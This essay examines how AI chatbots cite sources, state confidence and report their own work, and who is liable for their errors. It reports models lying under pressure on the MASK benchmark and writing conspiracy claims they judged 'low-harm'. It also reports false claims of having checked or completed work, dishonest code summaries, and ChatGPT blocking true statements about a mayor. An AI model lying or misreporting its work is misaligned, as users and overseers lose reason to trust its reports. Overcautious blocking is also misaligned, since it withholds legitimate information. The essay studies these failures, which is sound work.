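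The donated conversations give a better picture of everyday use. Amani and colleagues found that the citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the platform and setting. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the system had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page it had found. These unsupported claims were the least accurate. On ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. So the lack of a supporting source is a reason to doubt a claim, though many such claims are presumably true.

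Auditors can also get a misleading result by testing models through a developer channel instead of the consumer products. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked the same mental health questions through both. Citations were missing from 7.3% of the consumer products' answers and 19.8% of answers from the developer channel, where one OpenAI model used search on only half of the questions.

AI models did most of the judging in these audits, and they are not very good at it. Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on 100 cases and found a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on deliberately difficult citations. On factual support they scored between 0.65 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and the differences between them could have been due to chance. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation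 Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that automated checkers disagree about what counts as support, and recommends relying on human labels. A difference of a few percentage points between two models in these audits therefore means little. The gap between GPT-5.4's share of working links and its share of supported claims is probably too large for bad judging to explain.

### Where the support gets lost

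Deep research systems usually divide the work among several agents. One agent reads pages, another writes notes, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to the children's game of telephone. They checked each agent's sentences against the material that agent had received, which allowed them to see where an error began. They distinguish four errors:

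- the agent adds something that its material doesn't support;
- it relies on a note that had no citation;
- it uses a properly cited note but drops the citation;
- it keeps some of the citations a sentence needs and loses others.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 4% of the snippets from single pages had errors, compared with 71% of sampled sentences from the agent that wrote research notes. Most of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the orchestrator, and about two-thirds of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. In those cases the evidence was in the system, but readers of the report couldn't find it.

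Some of the damage seems easy to repair. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it the original snippets instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5% without making the reports worse. The gain is modest, but neither change required a better model.

### Ten claims at 95% each

Even with a high support rate, many long answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. If an answer makes ten claims, and each has an independent 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 77%, Claude Opus 4.5's rate in the comparison of 14 models, the chance would be about 7%. For a 95% chance that all ten are supported, each claim would need a support rate of about 99.5%.

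The reports from GPT-5's deep research mode averaged about 142 statements. If each statement had a 95% chance of being supported, a report of that length would contain about seven unsupported statements on average, and only one report in 1,400 would contain none.

Errors tend to cluster, because one misread page can spoil several sentences. If 5% of claims are unsupported on average, then in the most extreme case 95% of answers would have no unsupported claims and 5% would have only unsupported claims. Clustering therefore makes flawless answers more common at the same average error rate. It also makes spot-checks less informative about other answers, since a reader may happen to check a good one. A spot-check can also miss a problem within the answer being checked. If one of its ten claims is unsupported, a reader who checks two at random has only a 20% chance of finding it.

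### Whether the source led to the claim

If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany, it can answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then find a page that agrees and cite it. The page supports the answer but did not help produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement.

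An unfaithful citation does no harm to a reader who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital, but it can mislead readers when facts change. If the laboratory corrects its figure for lead from 18 to 24 micrograms, a system that answers from memory may keep giving 18 as long as it can find an old article to cite, and its users will think it looked the figure up.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents, for post-rationalization. They had it answer questions with citations. They then added a short phrase from each answer to a document that the answer had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. If the model now cited the altered document, it was probably matching words instead of reporting where its answer came from. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, and 57% of the time when it was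 one the model had judged relevant but not cited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model. In one case the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

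The planted words attracted the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two studies used different models and counted cases differently.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same test without the planted words, as a control. The control mattered most when they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and every time without them, so the high rate is not by itself evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for a similar test without this control, so that figure is hard to interpret.

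Training models to answer correctly may not teach them to cite faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan compared a model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. None cited significantly more faithfully than the original model, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. The result may not hold for much larger models, but it makes sense, because the reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on which page the model cites.

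In the planting test, the planted words make the cartoon page look slightly more relevant, so a change of citation doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. A more direct test, which Wallat and colleagues describe but did not run, is to alter the fact in the cited document. If a tester changes 18 to 24 in the laboratory's letter and the system still answers 18, the letter probably didn't determine the answer. Even this test can mislead if two documents give the same figure, because the system may have used both and can fall back on either, so the tester has to change both.

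### What a signature proves

Photographs, recordings and documents can carry signed records of their provenance. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching these records to files.

A C2PA record contains statements about a file, such as which camera took a picture, what edits somebody made, or that an AI system generated it. It also contains a hash, a short code that software computes from the file's contents and that changes if anyone alters the file. The signer's device or program signs the record with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to the signer, which may be a camera maker, a software company, a newspaper or an AI developer. Anyone with the right software can recompute the hash and check the signature.

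If a picture editor crops a signed photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that describes the crop and refers to the earlier record. If someone alters the photograph in another program and leaves the old record attached, the hash in that record no longer matches the photograph.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The statements in the record are still only as reliable as the signer and the signer's equipment. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. *Rolling Stone* could have signed "A Rape on Campus", and the signature would have proved only that the magazine published the article and that nobody had altered it.

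A missing provenance record proves little. Many websites strip these records from uploaded files, screenshots don't copy them, and forgers have no reason to add them. Labelling laws may make the records more common, but can't add them to old pictures. When a record survives, it can settle some questions quickly. If the fake picture of burning ambulances that Grok accepted had carried a signed statement that an AI system generated it, that would have been reason enough to reject it.

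Signatures help less with claims, because a signature covers an exact file. If a chatbot paraphrases a signed article, the signature doesn't cover the new sentence. The chatbot has to record which article it used, and somebody still has to check that the article supports the sentence.

### One claim that looks like many

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that three pupils at a school went to hospital with lead poisoning. The user posts this on a forum. An AI-run website writes a story based on the post, and a second AI-run website rewrites the story. When another user asks about the school, the chatbot's search finds both websites, and it repeats its mistake, citing them. Both pages exist and support the claim, and they may well have led the chatbot to it this time, but nobody in the chain spoke to a hospital.

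The citations become circular if the first website updates its story and cites the second as confirmation. A reader who follows the links will then never reach anyone who found anything out. Copying a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true, so the reader should give the two stories no more weight than the chatbot's first answer.

None of the audits above measured how often this happens, but the conditions for it exist. Marchal and colleagues expect AI agents to rely increasingly on other agents, and note that people now use language models to create entire encyclopedias. AI systems also draw heavily on a few sources. Stanford HAI found that English Wikipedia was the most cited source across the six chatbots it tested, and among the top three in every region, including those where it asked questions in Arabic, Russian or Turkish. If six chatbots give the same answer because they all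 drew on the same Wikipedia article, their answers count as one source.

Copies also preserve errors after the source corrects them. If the laboratory corrects its figure and the newspaper updates its story, six websites that rewrote the story may still give the old number. A system that counts pages will then find six for the old figure and two for the new one.

A system with good records could avoid both mistakes by tracing each page back through its sources until it reaches someone who measured, witnessed or asked, then counting those people instead of the pages. If the trail returns to a page the system has already visited, the claim has no origin on that trail. If the trail stops before reaching such a person, the system can't tell whether two pages are independent and should not assume they are.

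### If hardly anyone clicks

One objection is that few readers will look at any of this. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes research suggesting that people who get news from AI prefer its answers to clicking on individual stories, even though they know the answers are imperfect. This is evidence about preferences rather than clicks, and some people do follow links. Perplexity sent 146,000 visits to the *New York Times* in January 2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review's account of the Tow Center test, though such visits were a small part of publishers' traffic.

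Unread links may even do harm. The same account quotes a BBC warning that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand such as the BBC, even if it is wrong. If nobody checks the links, an answer gains this trust whether or not the cited sources support it.

Most people never read a restaurant's inspection report either, but they benefit when an inspector makes the restaurant clean its kitchen. Auditors can do something similar for chatbots if there are records to inspect. Venkit and colleagues made about 80,000 comparisons between statements and sources, which they could not have done if the systems had given no sources. An auditor who finds that a chatbot often misreads council websites can press the company to fix the problem for everyone. However, auditors will find it harder to test realistic questions without access to what users ask.

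Publishers can use provenance to find out what happens to their work. In the Tow Center test, Perplexity Pro cited republished copies of *Texas Tribune* articles in three of ten queries, despite the company's partnership with the paper. If the *Tribune* corrects an article, the correction may never reach those copies. Other AI systems can use provenance too, and models already test links before answering. They can check every citation in a 142-statement report, which hardly any human reader would do.

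### A record for one claim

A complete log of everything an agent did would contain much of this information, but an auditor might have to read through 150 searches to find the one that mattered. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should instead link each important claim to its evidence, keep contradictions visible, and make checking easy. The web standard PROV can already describe files, the activities that produced them, and the people or programs responsible, but it does not by itself show how evidence bears on a claim.

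A minimal record for the claim about the school's water might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Water from the school's kitchen tap contained 18 micrograms of lead per litre on 12 May. |
| Source | The laboratory's letter to the school, 19 May, page 1, on the local newspaper's website |
| Passage | "Kitchen tap, sampled 12 May: lead 18 µg/L" |
| Support | An editor compared the claim with the passage on 2 June, and they match. |
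| Route | The system opened the letter before it wrote the claim. In a test with an altered copy that said 24, it answered 24. |
| Access | The laboratory measured the lead in a sample that the caretaker had collected. |
| Independence | The newspaper's article and two websites also give the figure, but all three took it from this letter. No second laboratory has tested the water. |
| Conflicting evidence | The school says that the water is safe. Its figure comes from a sample taken after a plumber replaced the tap. |
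| Last check for corrections | 3 June, none found |

Some of these entries will often be "unknown", especially the route, since few systems are tested with altered documents. An "unknown" entry is still useful because it shows an auditor what remains to be checked. If the laboratory later finds that its instrument had drifted, the newspaper and the chatbot's developer can search their records for the letter and correct every claim that relied on it.

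## What does honesty require of a speaker who was not there?

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent, "I checked the laboratory's letter about the school's water, and the figure is 18 micrograms," but the record shows that it never opened the letter. The figure is right, but the chatbot has misled the parent about how much reason there is to believe it. An eyewitness often doesn't need to explain how they know something, because listeners can guess. A chatbot has almost never witnessed what it describes, and a listener can't tell from a fluent sentence whether it has just read a document, worked something out, or produced a number that sounded familiar.

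### Truthful systems and honest ones

One early proposal for governing what AI systems say left most of this out on purpose. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated three properties:

- A system is truthful if whatever it states is true.
- It is honest if it believes whatever it states.
- It is undeluded if whatever it believes is true.

An honest system is therefore truthful if it is also undeluded, but not if it believes the laboratory's old figure. A system that has no beliefs and says nothing meets the definitions of honest, undeluded and truthful, so developers also have to aim for usefulness.

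Evans and colleagues recommended standards of truthfulness rather than honesty, mainly because outsiders can compare a statement with the world but have no agreed way to find out what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. A developer could evade an honesty rule by building a system too opaque to examine. A system with many parts could defeat the rule's purpose without anyone intending it, much as a company can mislead customers through a spokesperson who sincerely believes what her colleagues know to be false. And training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could produce a system that believes the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. For example, if a car dealer's chatbot came to believe that every car on the lot was a bargain, it would pass any test of honesty when it told customers so.

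No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard prohibits only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could have recognised this. The system's motive doesn't matter. A chatbot that repeats a wrong asylum allowance from Stirling Council's page is probably not negligent, because an official source supported the figure. Copilot was probably negligent when it gave the date of Pope Francis's death and still called him the current pope.

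A system can meet this standard and still mislead people. It could tell a parent that the school's water passed its latest test without mentioning that a plumber had replaced the tap just before the test. Evans and colleagues also wanted AI systems to avoid misleading people, to be well calibrated, and to be open about the limits of their knowledge, but they thought these aims were too vague to enforce. They suggested that users could ask a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would call the earlier answer misleading. A truthful system would have to answer that correctly, but only users who already suspect something will ask.

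The standard also does little to test whether a speaker has grounds for a claim. If a text-only model writes that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead and happens to be right, an evaluator who compares the sentence with the sample will find nothing wrong.

### What a model says under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found a way to test honesty without first settling whether models have beliefs in the human sense. They treat an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nobody is pushing it to say anything else. The test has four steps:

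1. The testers give the model a prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to say something false.
2. They ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer.
3. Another AI model works out which answer each response commits to, if any.
4. Software compares the statement under pressure with the belief, and counts a mismatch as a lie.

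For instance, a test might ask the model to write a press statement for a client who wants people to think that US poverty was below 5% in 2020. If the model makes that claim but gives the correct figure of 11.4% when asked neutrally, it has lied. If it believed the rate was 4%, it was inaccurate but honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the test, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and stand by an earlier false statement.

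The leading models of early 2025 all lied often. Among the ten whose rates Ren and colleagues list, the rate ranged from 27% of the examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. No model was openly honest in more than 46%, because models also evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

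The automated scoring is imperfect. It agreed with human labels on 86% of 150 examples. In a separate check, the testers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier response had been honest. Its answers matched the test's verdicts in 84% of clear cases, which suggests the test detects something like lying.

Some later models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a MASK honesty rate of 95% for that model and 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the same scale, which counts evasion as honest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored about 73%. However, Anthropic uses the public examples, which may have appeared in a model's training data. Scale AI, which helped create the test, keeps another 500 examples private.

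Other developers' results vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model scored only about 45%, similar to most of the models compared with it, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that larger and more capable models were not reliably more honest, and that honesty differed a lot between model families of similar accuracy. So honesty seems to depend heavily on how developers train their models, and a model can lose it again.

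Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, reports that the model scored lower on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt (a business's standing instructions to the model) steered it towards such claims, it wrote that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model identified these claims as false but judged them "low-harm". That judgement may often be correct, but a reader can't tell which statements the model has judged this way. A parent who reads that the school's water is safe needs the model to believe it, whatever harm the model thinks a false answer would do.

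Ren and colleagues deliberately tested only for false statements, not for the omission of true ones. The comparison also can't detect when a model says what it believes but exaggerates its confidence, hides that it is guessing, or claims to have checked something it didn't.

### Confidence, and why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

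Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from others. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors by using a text generator as a test of whether sentences are true. A sentence passes if the generator gives it more than a certain probability. If the test often misclassifies birthdays, the generator must often produce false ones, and its error rate is at least roughly twice the test's. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

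Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one in four chance of being right. One model guesses and the other abstains.

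| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score with no penalty | Score at minus 3 per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The guesser wins under the usual rule and loses badly once wrong answers cost three points. With that penalty, a model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which equals 4*p* − 3. This is more than the zero points for abstaining only if *p* is above 75%. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, so a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

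Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state in each question the confidence required to answer. They argue that adding a few specialised tests of guessing would not be enough while the tests that decide a model's reputation still reward guessing. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still improves a model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

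Current models differ widely in how much they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web access. It reports the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three are from the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon.

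| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |

A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59% on the other 30, it gives about 18 wrong answers, so about four-fifths of its answers are right. If another model gets only 50 right but has a rate of 4%, it gives two wrong answers, and 96% of its answers are right. The model with more knowledge would be the worse witness, at least for a listener who can't check. In fact, GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement,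 since a model that always abstained would score 0%. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as right answers.

The range from 4% to 59% suggests that grading isn't the whole explanation for guessing, since these companies compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet some of their models usually abstain when they don't know. The choice of penalty matters too. Anthropic reports a net score for its own models on AA-Omniscience that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This is a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever a model is more than 50% confident. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and its net score hardly changed, so the extra answers included about as many wrong ones as right ones. That is roughly neutral under this penalty, but a reader who believed all the extra answers would have been wrong about half the time.

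A model that is well calibrated on general facts may be poorly calibrated on other judgements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from an exercise with expert biologists, that Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It tended to overestimate how new a small variation on existing work was. An AI reporter with the same weakness would repeatedly overstate to its editor how new its stories were.

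### Saying how one knows

A well-calibrated speaker who says "probably" still hasn't told the listener what to check. A chatbot could have at least four kinds of grounds for a statement about the school's water:

- Observed: "The sensor on the kitchen tap reads 18 micrograms."
- Read: "The laboratory's letter gives 18 micrograms."
- Inferred: "The letter gives 18 for the kitchen tap, and the classroom tap is on the same pipe, so it may have a similar problem."
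- Recalled: "Old pipes often put lead in school water, but I haven't looked up this school."

A parent who doubts these statements would check each one differently, by asking when someone last calibrated the sensor, opening the letter, asking a plumber about the pipes, or searching for the school's own test results. If the chatbot says only that the classroom tap has a lead problem, the parent might look for a test result that doesn't exist.

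Some languages have grammatical forms, which linguists call evidentials, that show how the speaker knows something. In Turkish, a speaker who saw Ali arrive would normally say *Ali geldi*, while one who heard about it, or inferred it from his coat in the hall, would say *Ali gelmiş*. Tariana, a language of the north-west Amazon, has separate markers for what the speaker saw, sensed in another way, inferred from visible evidence, assumed from general knowledge, or heard from someone else. Speakers of such languages can still lie about both the facts and how they know them, but they can't as easily omit how they know.

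A rule for AI systems wouldn't have to be so strict. Turkish speakers normally use the *geldi* form for well-established history, such as the fall of Constantinople, even though nobody alive saw it. Chatbots could similarly state the boiling point of ethanol without a source label, and label only claims that are recent, local, disputed or important to a decision. None of the Tariana markers exactly fits what a model learned in training, either. It resembles hearsay, but the model usually can't identify the source.

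A model may be unable to identify which kind of grounds it has, but it doesn't always need to, because the software around it can record whether it ran a search, opened a file or read a sensor. If the record is empty, the developer's software could label the answer "from memory" regardless of the model's output. If the record isn't empty, a label such as "read" is less certain, because a system can open a page and still answer from memory.

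Models sometimes claim grounds they could not have. In one version of this, which Anthropic calls input hallucination, a model invents or misrepresents the contents of a file, a tool's output or an earlier message. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes tests for models that claim to have tools nobody gave them, or make up the contents of missing inputs. If a parent asks for a summary of the laboratory's letter but forgets to attach it, an honest chatbot has to say that no letter was attached. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less often than earlier models. These errors are among the easiest for a developer to detect, because software can check whether a file was attached.

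### Checks that nobody made

People reasonably believe a claim more firmly if someone says they have checked it. Suppose a system drafts 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and a proper check would catch 18 of the 20 false ones and pass all the true ones. About 98% of the 82 remaining claims would be true. If the system skips the check but says it did it, its readers will be 98% confident in claims of which only 80% are true. They are also less likely to check for themselves.

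In 2023, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that it had double-checked invented cases in legal databases it couldn't search. Newer systems can make such checks but don't always do it. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises what Anthropic disclosed in June about 886 real sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5. The model repeatedly skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and presented guesses as facts. Neither failure comes from a lack of ability, so a more capable model would not necessarily avoid them.

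According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the new model in the same disclosure gave dishonest code summaries in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a very large improvement, but the failures in real sessions show that a good test result doesn't guarantee honest reports at work. Even at the 4.6% rate, an agent that writes 100 summaries a day would produce four or five dishonest ones.

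Anthropic now scores false claims of completion separately. AI investigators put each model through about 4,100 simulated situations, and one measure is how far the model claims that a task is "complete, successful, or verified when it is not". Another covers failures to disclose bad or lazy work. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models. Because the investigators were Anthropic's own AI models, they may have missed some false claims that a specialist would have noticed.

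A model can be asked what it did, but its answer needs support of its own. Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a machine's report about itself as evidence. The report must be about the system that produces it, and the state it describes must help to cause it. She applied these conditions to small models' statements about consciousness, and no system she studied met both. The same conditions apply to "I checked the letter". In a system with several agents, the agent that writes the answer may say "I" about a check that another agent was supposed to make. And if training has taught a model that good answers contain the words "I have verified this", it may write them whether or not it verified anything.

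Developers can test the second condition by giving a system the same task twice, once with the checking tool on and once with it off. If the system says "I checked" both times, that statement is no evidence that it checked. This would be a stronger test than the one in which GPT-4o admitted its lies, because GPT-4o only had to compare an earlier statement with the facts as it understood them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text isn't a reliable record of their work. Anthropic found slightly more cases in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5 where the reasoning would have surprised someone who had seen only the answer. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. The software's log of searches, opened files and completed tests is safer evidence, because the model doesn't write it. A system could be allowed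 to say "I checked" only when the log contains a matching entry.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new version of its constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times in 2025.

Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less certainty than it has. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The usual benchmarks contradict this ranking by giving no answer and a wrong answer the same score. GPT-6.2 Astra's record also falls short of it, since the ranking places no answer above every one of those wrong answers.

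The two documents are less specific about grounds. Anthropic tells Claude not to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or misleading implications. That would rule out presenting a remembered figure as if it came from the laboratory's letter. OpenAI wants its models to be forthright about what they know and how confident they are. Neither rule routinely requires the model to say whether it read a claim or recalled it.

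Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and not to pass off weaker work as its best. OpenAI asks its models to be forthright about their actions, especially surprising or consequential ones. Anthropic's wording fits skipped checks better, because skipping a check isn't an action, and users may not find out in time to be surprised.

The companies also differ on exceptions. The Model Spec lets a user override the default rule against lying with an explicit instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, but it applies the rule only to sincere assertions, so Claude may write a persuasive essay or play a character. Whether an assertion is sincere matters for the conspiracy theories that Mythos 5.1 wrote. A novelist who asks for a speech by someone who thinks the moon landing was faked isn't deceived by it, but a customer who sincerely asks a business's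 chatbot about the landing is deceived if the system prompt makes it say the same thing.

### Whether honest answers would be useless

A common objection is that a chatbot that met all these duties would add too many qualifications to every answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that precise honesty can sound unnatural, as when a model says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Too much hedging can also be evasive. Anthropic counts overly hedged answers on sensitive political and social topics as a fault, and on MASK a model can avoid lying by refusing to commit itself.

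Constant hedging is useless, and it fails the duty of confidence because it expresses the same doubt about answers that deserve different amounts. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If it hedges all 100, the user learns nothing about which to check. If it hedges only 15, including eight of the wrong ones, then 83 of the 85 plain answers are right and more than half of the hedged ones are wrong, so the user can rely on the plain answers and check the other 15. A model that predicts its errors more accurately needs fewer hedges.

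A speaker can state the grounds for a claim in few words. "The laboratory's letter gives 18 micrograms" is hardly longer than "The water contains 18 micrograms", and "from memory" is two words. The position of a warning can matter more than its length. Meta AI's caveat about Ukrainian soldiers in France came in the sixth paragraph and would have been more useful in the first sentence.

When a chatbot abstains, the user may lose a useful answer, and how cautious it should be depends on the user. Someone who wants a lead to follow up may welcome an answer with a 30% chance of being right, as long as the chatbot states those odds, while a nurse checking a dose may want no answer below 99%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating confidence thresholds in tests, and a user could likewise ask a chatbot to answer only if it is at least 90% sure. Testers could check whether it complies by setting different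 thresholds and counting the errors at each one.

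## Who answers when an AI system's statement is wrong?

If a user asks a chatbot to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, as many as one in ten of its answers may still be wrong. When one is, somebody has to correct it, find out what caused the error, and perhaps pay for the harm. These duties fall to a person or a company because the chatbot has nothing to lose. This is part of what Sparrow and Flenady mean by the testimony gap.

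### Why responsibility makes errors rarer

Suppose a website publishes AI-written statements about local businesses. One in a hundred is false, and each false statement costs the business it describes £5,000 in lost trade, so the average harm is £50 per statement. An editor could check each statement for £20 and catch nine out of ten of the false ones, which would prevent an average of £45 of harm per statement. Checking would leave the website £25 better off per statement if it has to pay for the harm, but £20 worse off if it doesn't.

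If only one business in ten complains, the website also has no financial reason to check, because checking saves it just £4.50 in compensation. A complaint rate that low is realistic, since only about one in ten people who found errors about themselves in US newspapers reported them.

Knowing whom to contact about an error helps even when nobody has to pay for it. The Vallejo spokesman, for example, got The Dissent to fix its mistake the same day because he knew which reporter to write to. When a chatbot tells a stranger something false about a person, that person usually never finds out, and may not know whom to tell if they do.

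Liability can also make companies too cautious. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write his name, which blocked true statements about him as well as the false one.

### Who could have prevented it

Suppose a school district puts a chatbot on its website, using a model from an AI developer. The chatbot tells a parent that water from the kitchen tap passed its latest test, when it failed. The parent sends the answer to other families, and a local news site publishes it.

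| Who | How they could have prevented the error | How they can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to abstain when it has no test result | Improve the model for all its users |
| School district | Give the chatbot the laboratory's letters and restrict it to them | Fix the chatbot and write to parents |
| News site | Read the laboratory's letter before publishing | Attach a dated correction to the article |
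| Parent | Open the source, if the chatbot gave one | Tell the other families |

The developer can prevent the most errors, because improving the model helps every school that uses it, but it is unlikely to hear about this error. The district knows which letter is current. The news site is responsible for checking claims and has the last chance to stop the error before it reaches the public.

Chatbot companies often tell users to check important answers themselves. That is fair to a lawyer, who can look up a case in a legal database and may face a court fine for citing an invented one. It is less fair to the parent, who asked because they didn't know the answer and would reasonably expect the district to know about its own taps.

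### A company's chatbot speaks for the company

A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024. The chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt that bereaved travellers could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the reduction after a trip. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the refund, but didn't get it.

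Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly told them something untrue, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was right and another wrong, so a company can't escape responsibility for a false answer just by citing a page that says the opposite.

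The decision has limited legal weight because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts. It also established little about what a careful company would have to do, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

### Defamation suits

Moffatt was the airline's customer, but a chatbot can also harm people who have never used it. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The suit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation.

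In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* on several separate grounds. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he had seen OpenAI's general warnings about errors, so a reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. He soon found out that it was false and never published it. Walters had suffered no loss and had not asked OpenAI for a retraction. He also had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that it acted with actual malice, which in US law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is.

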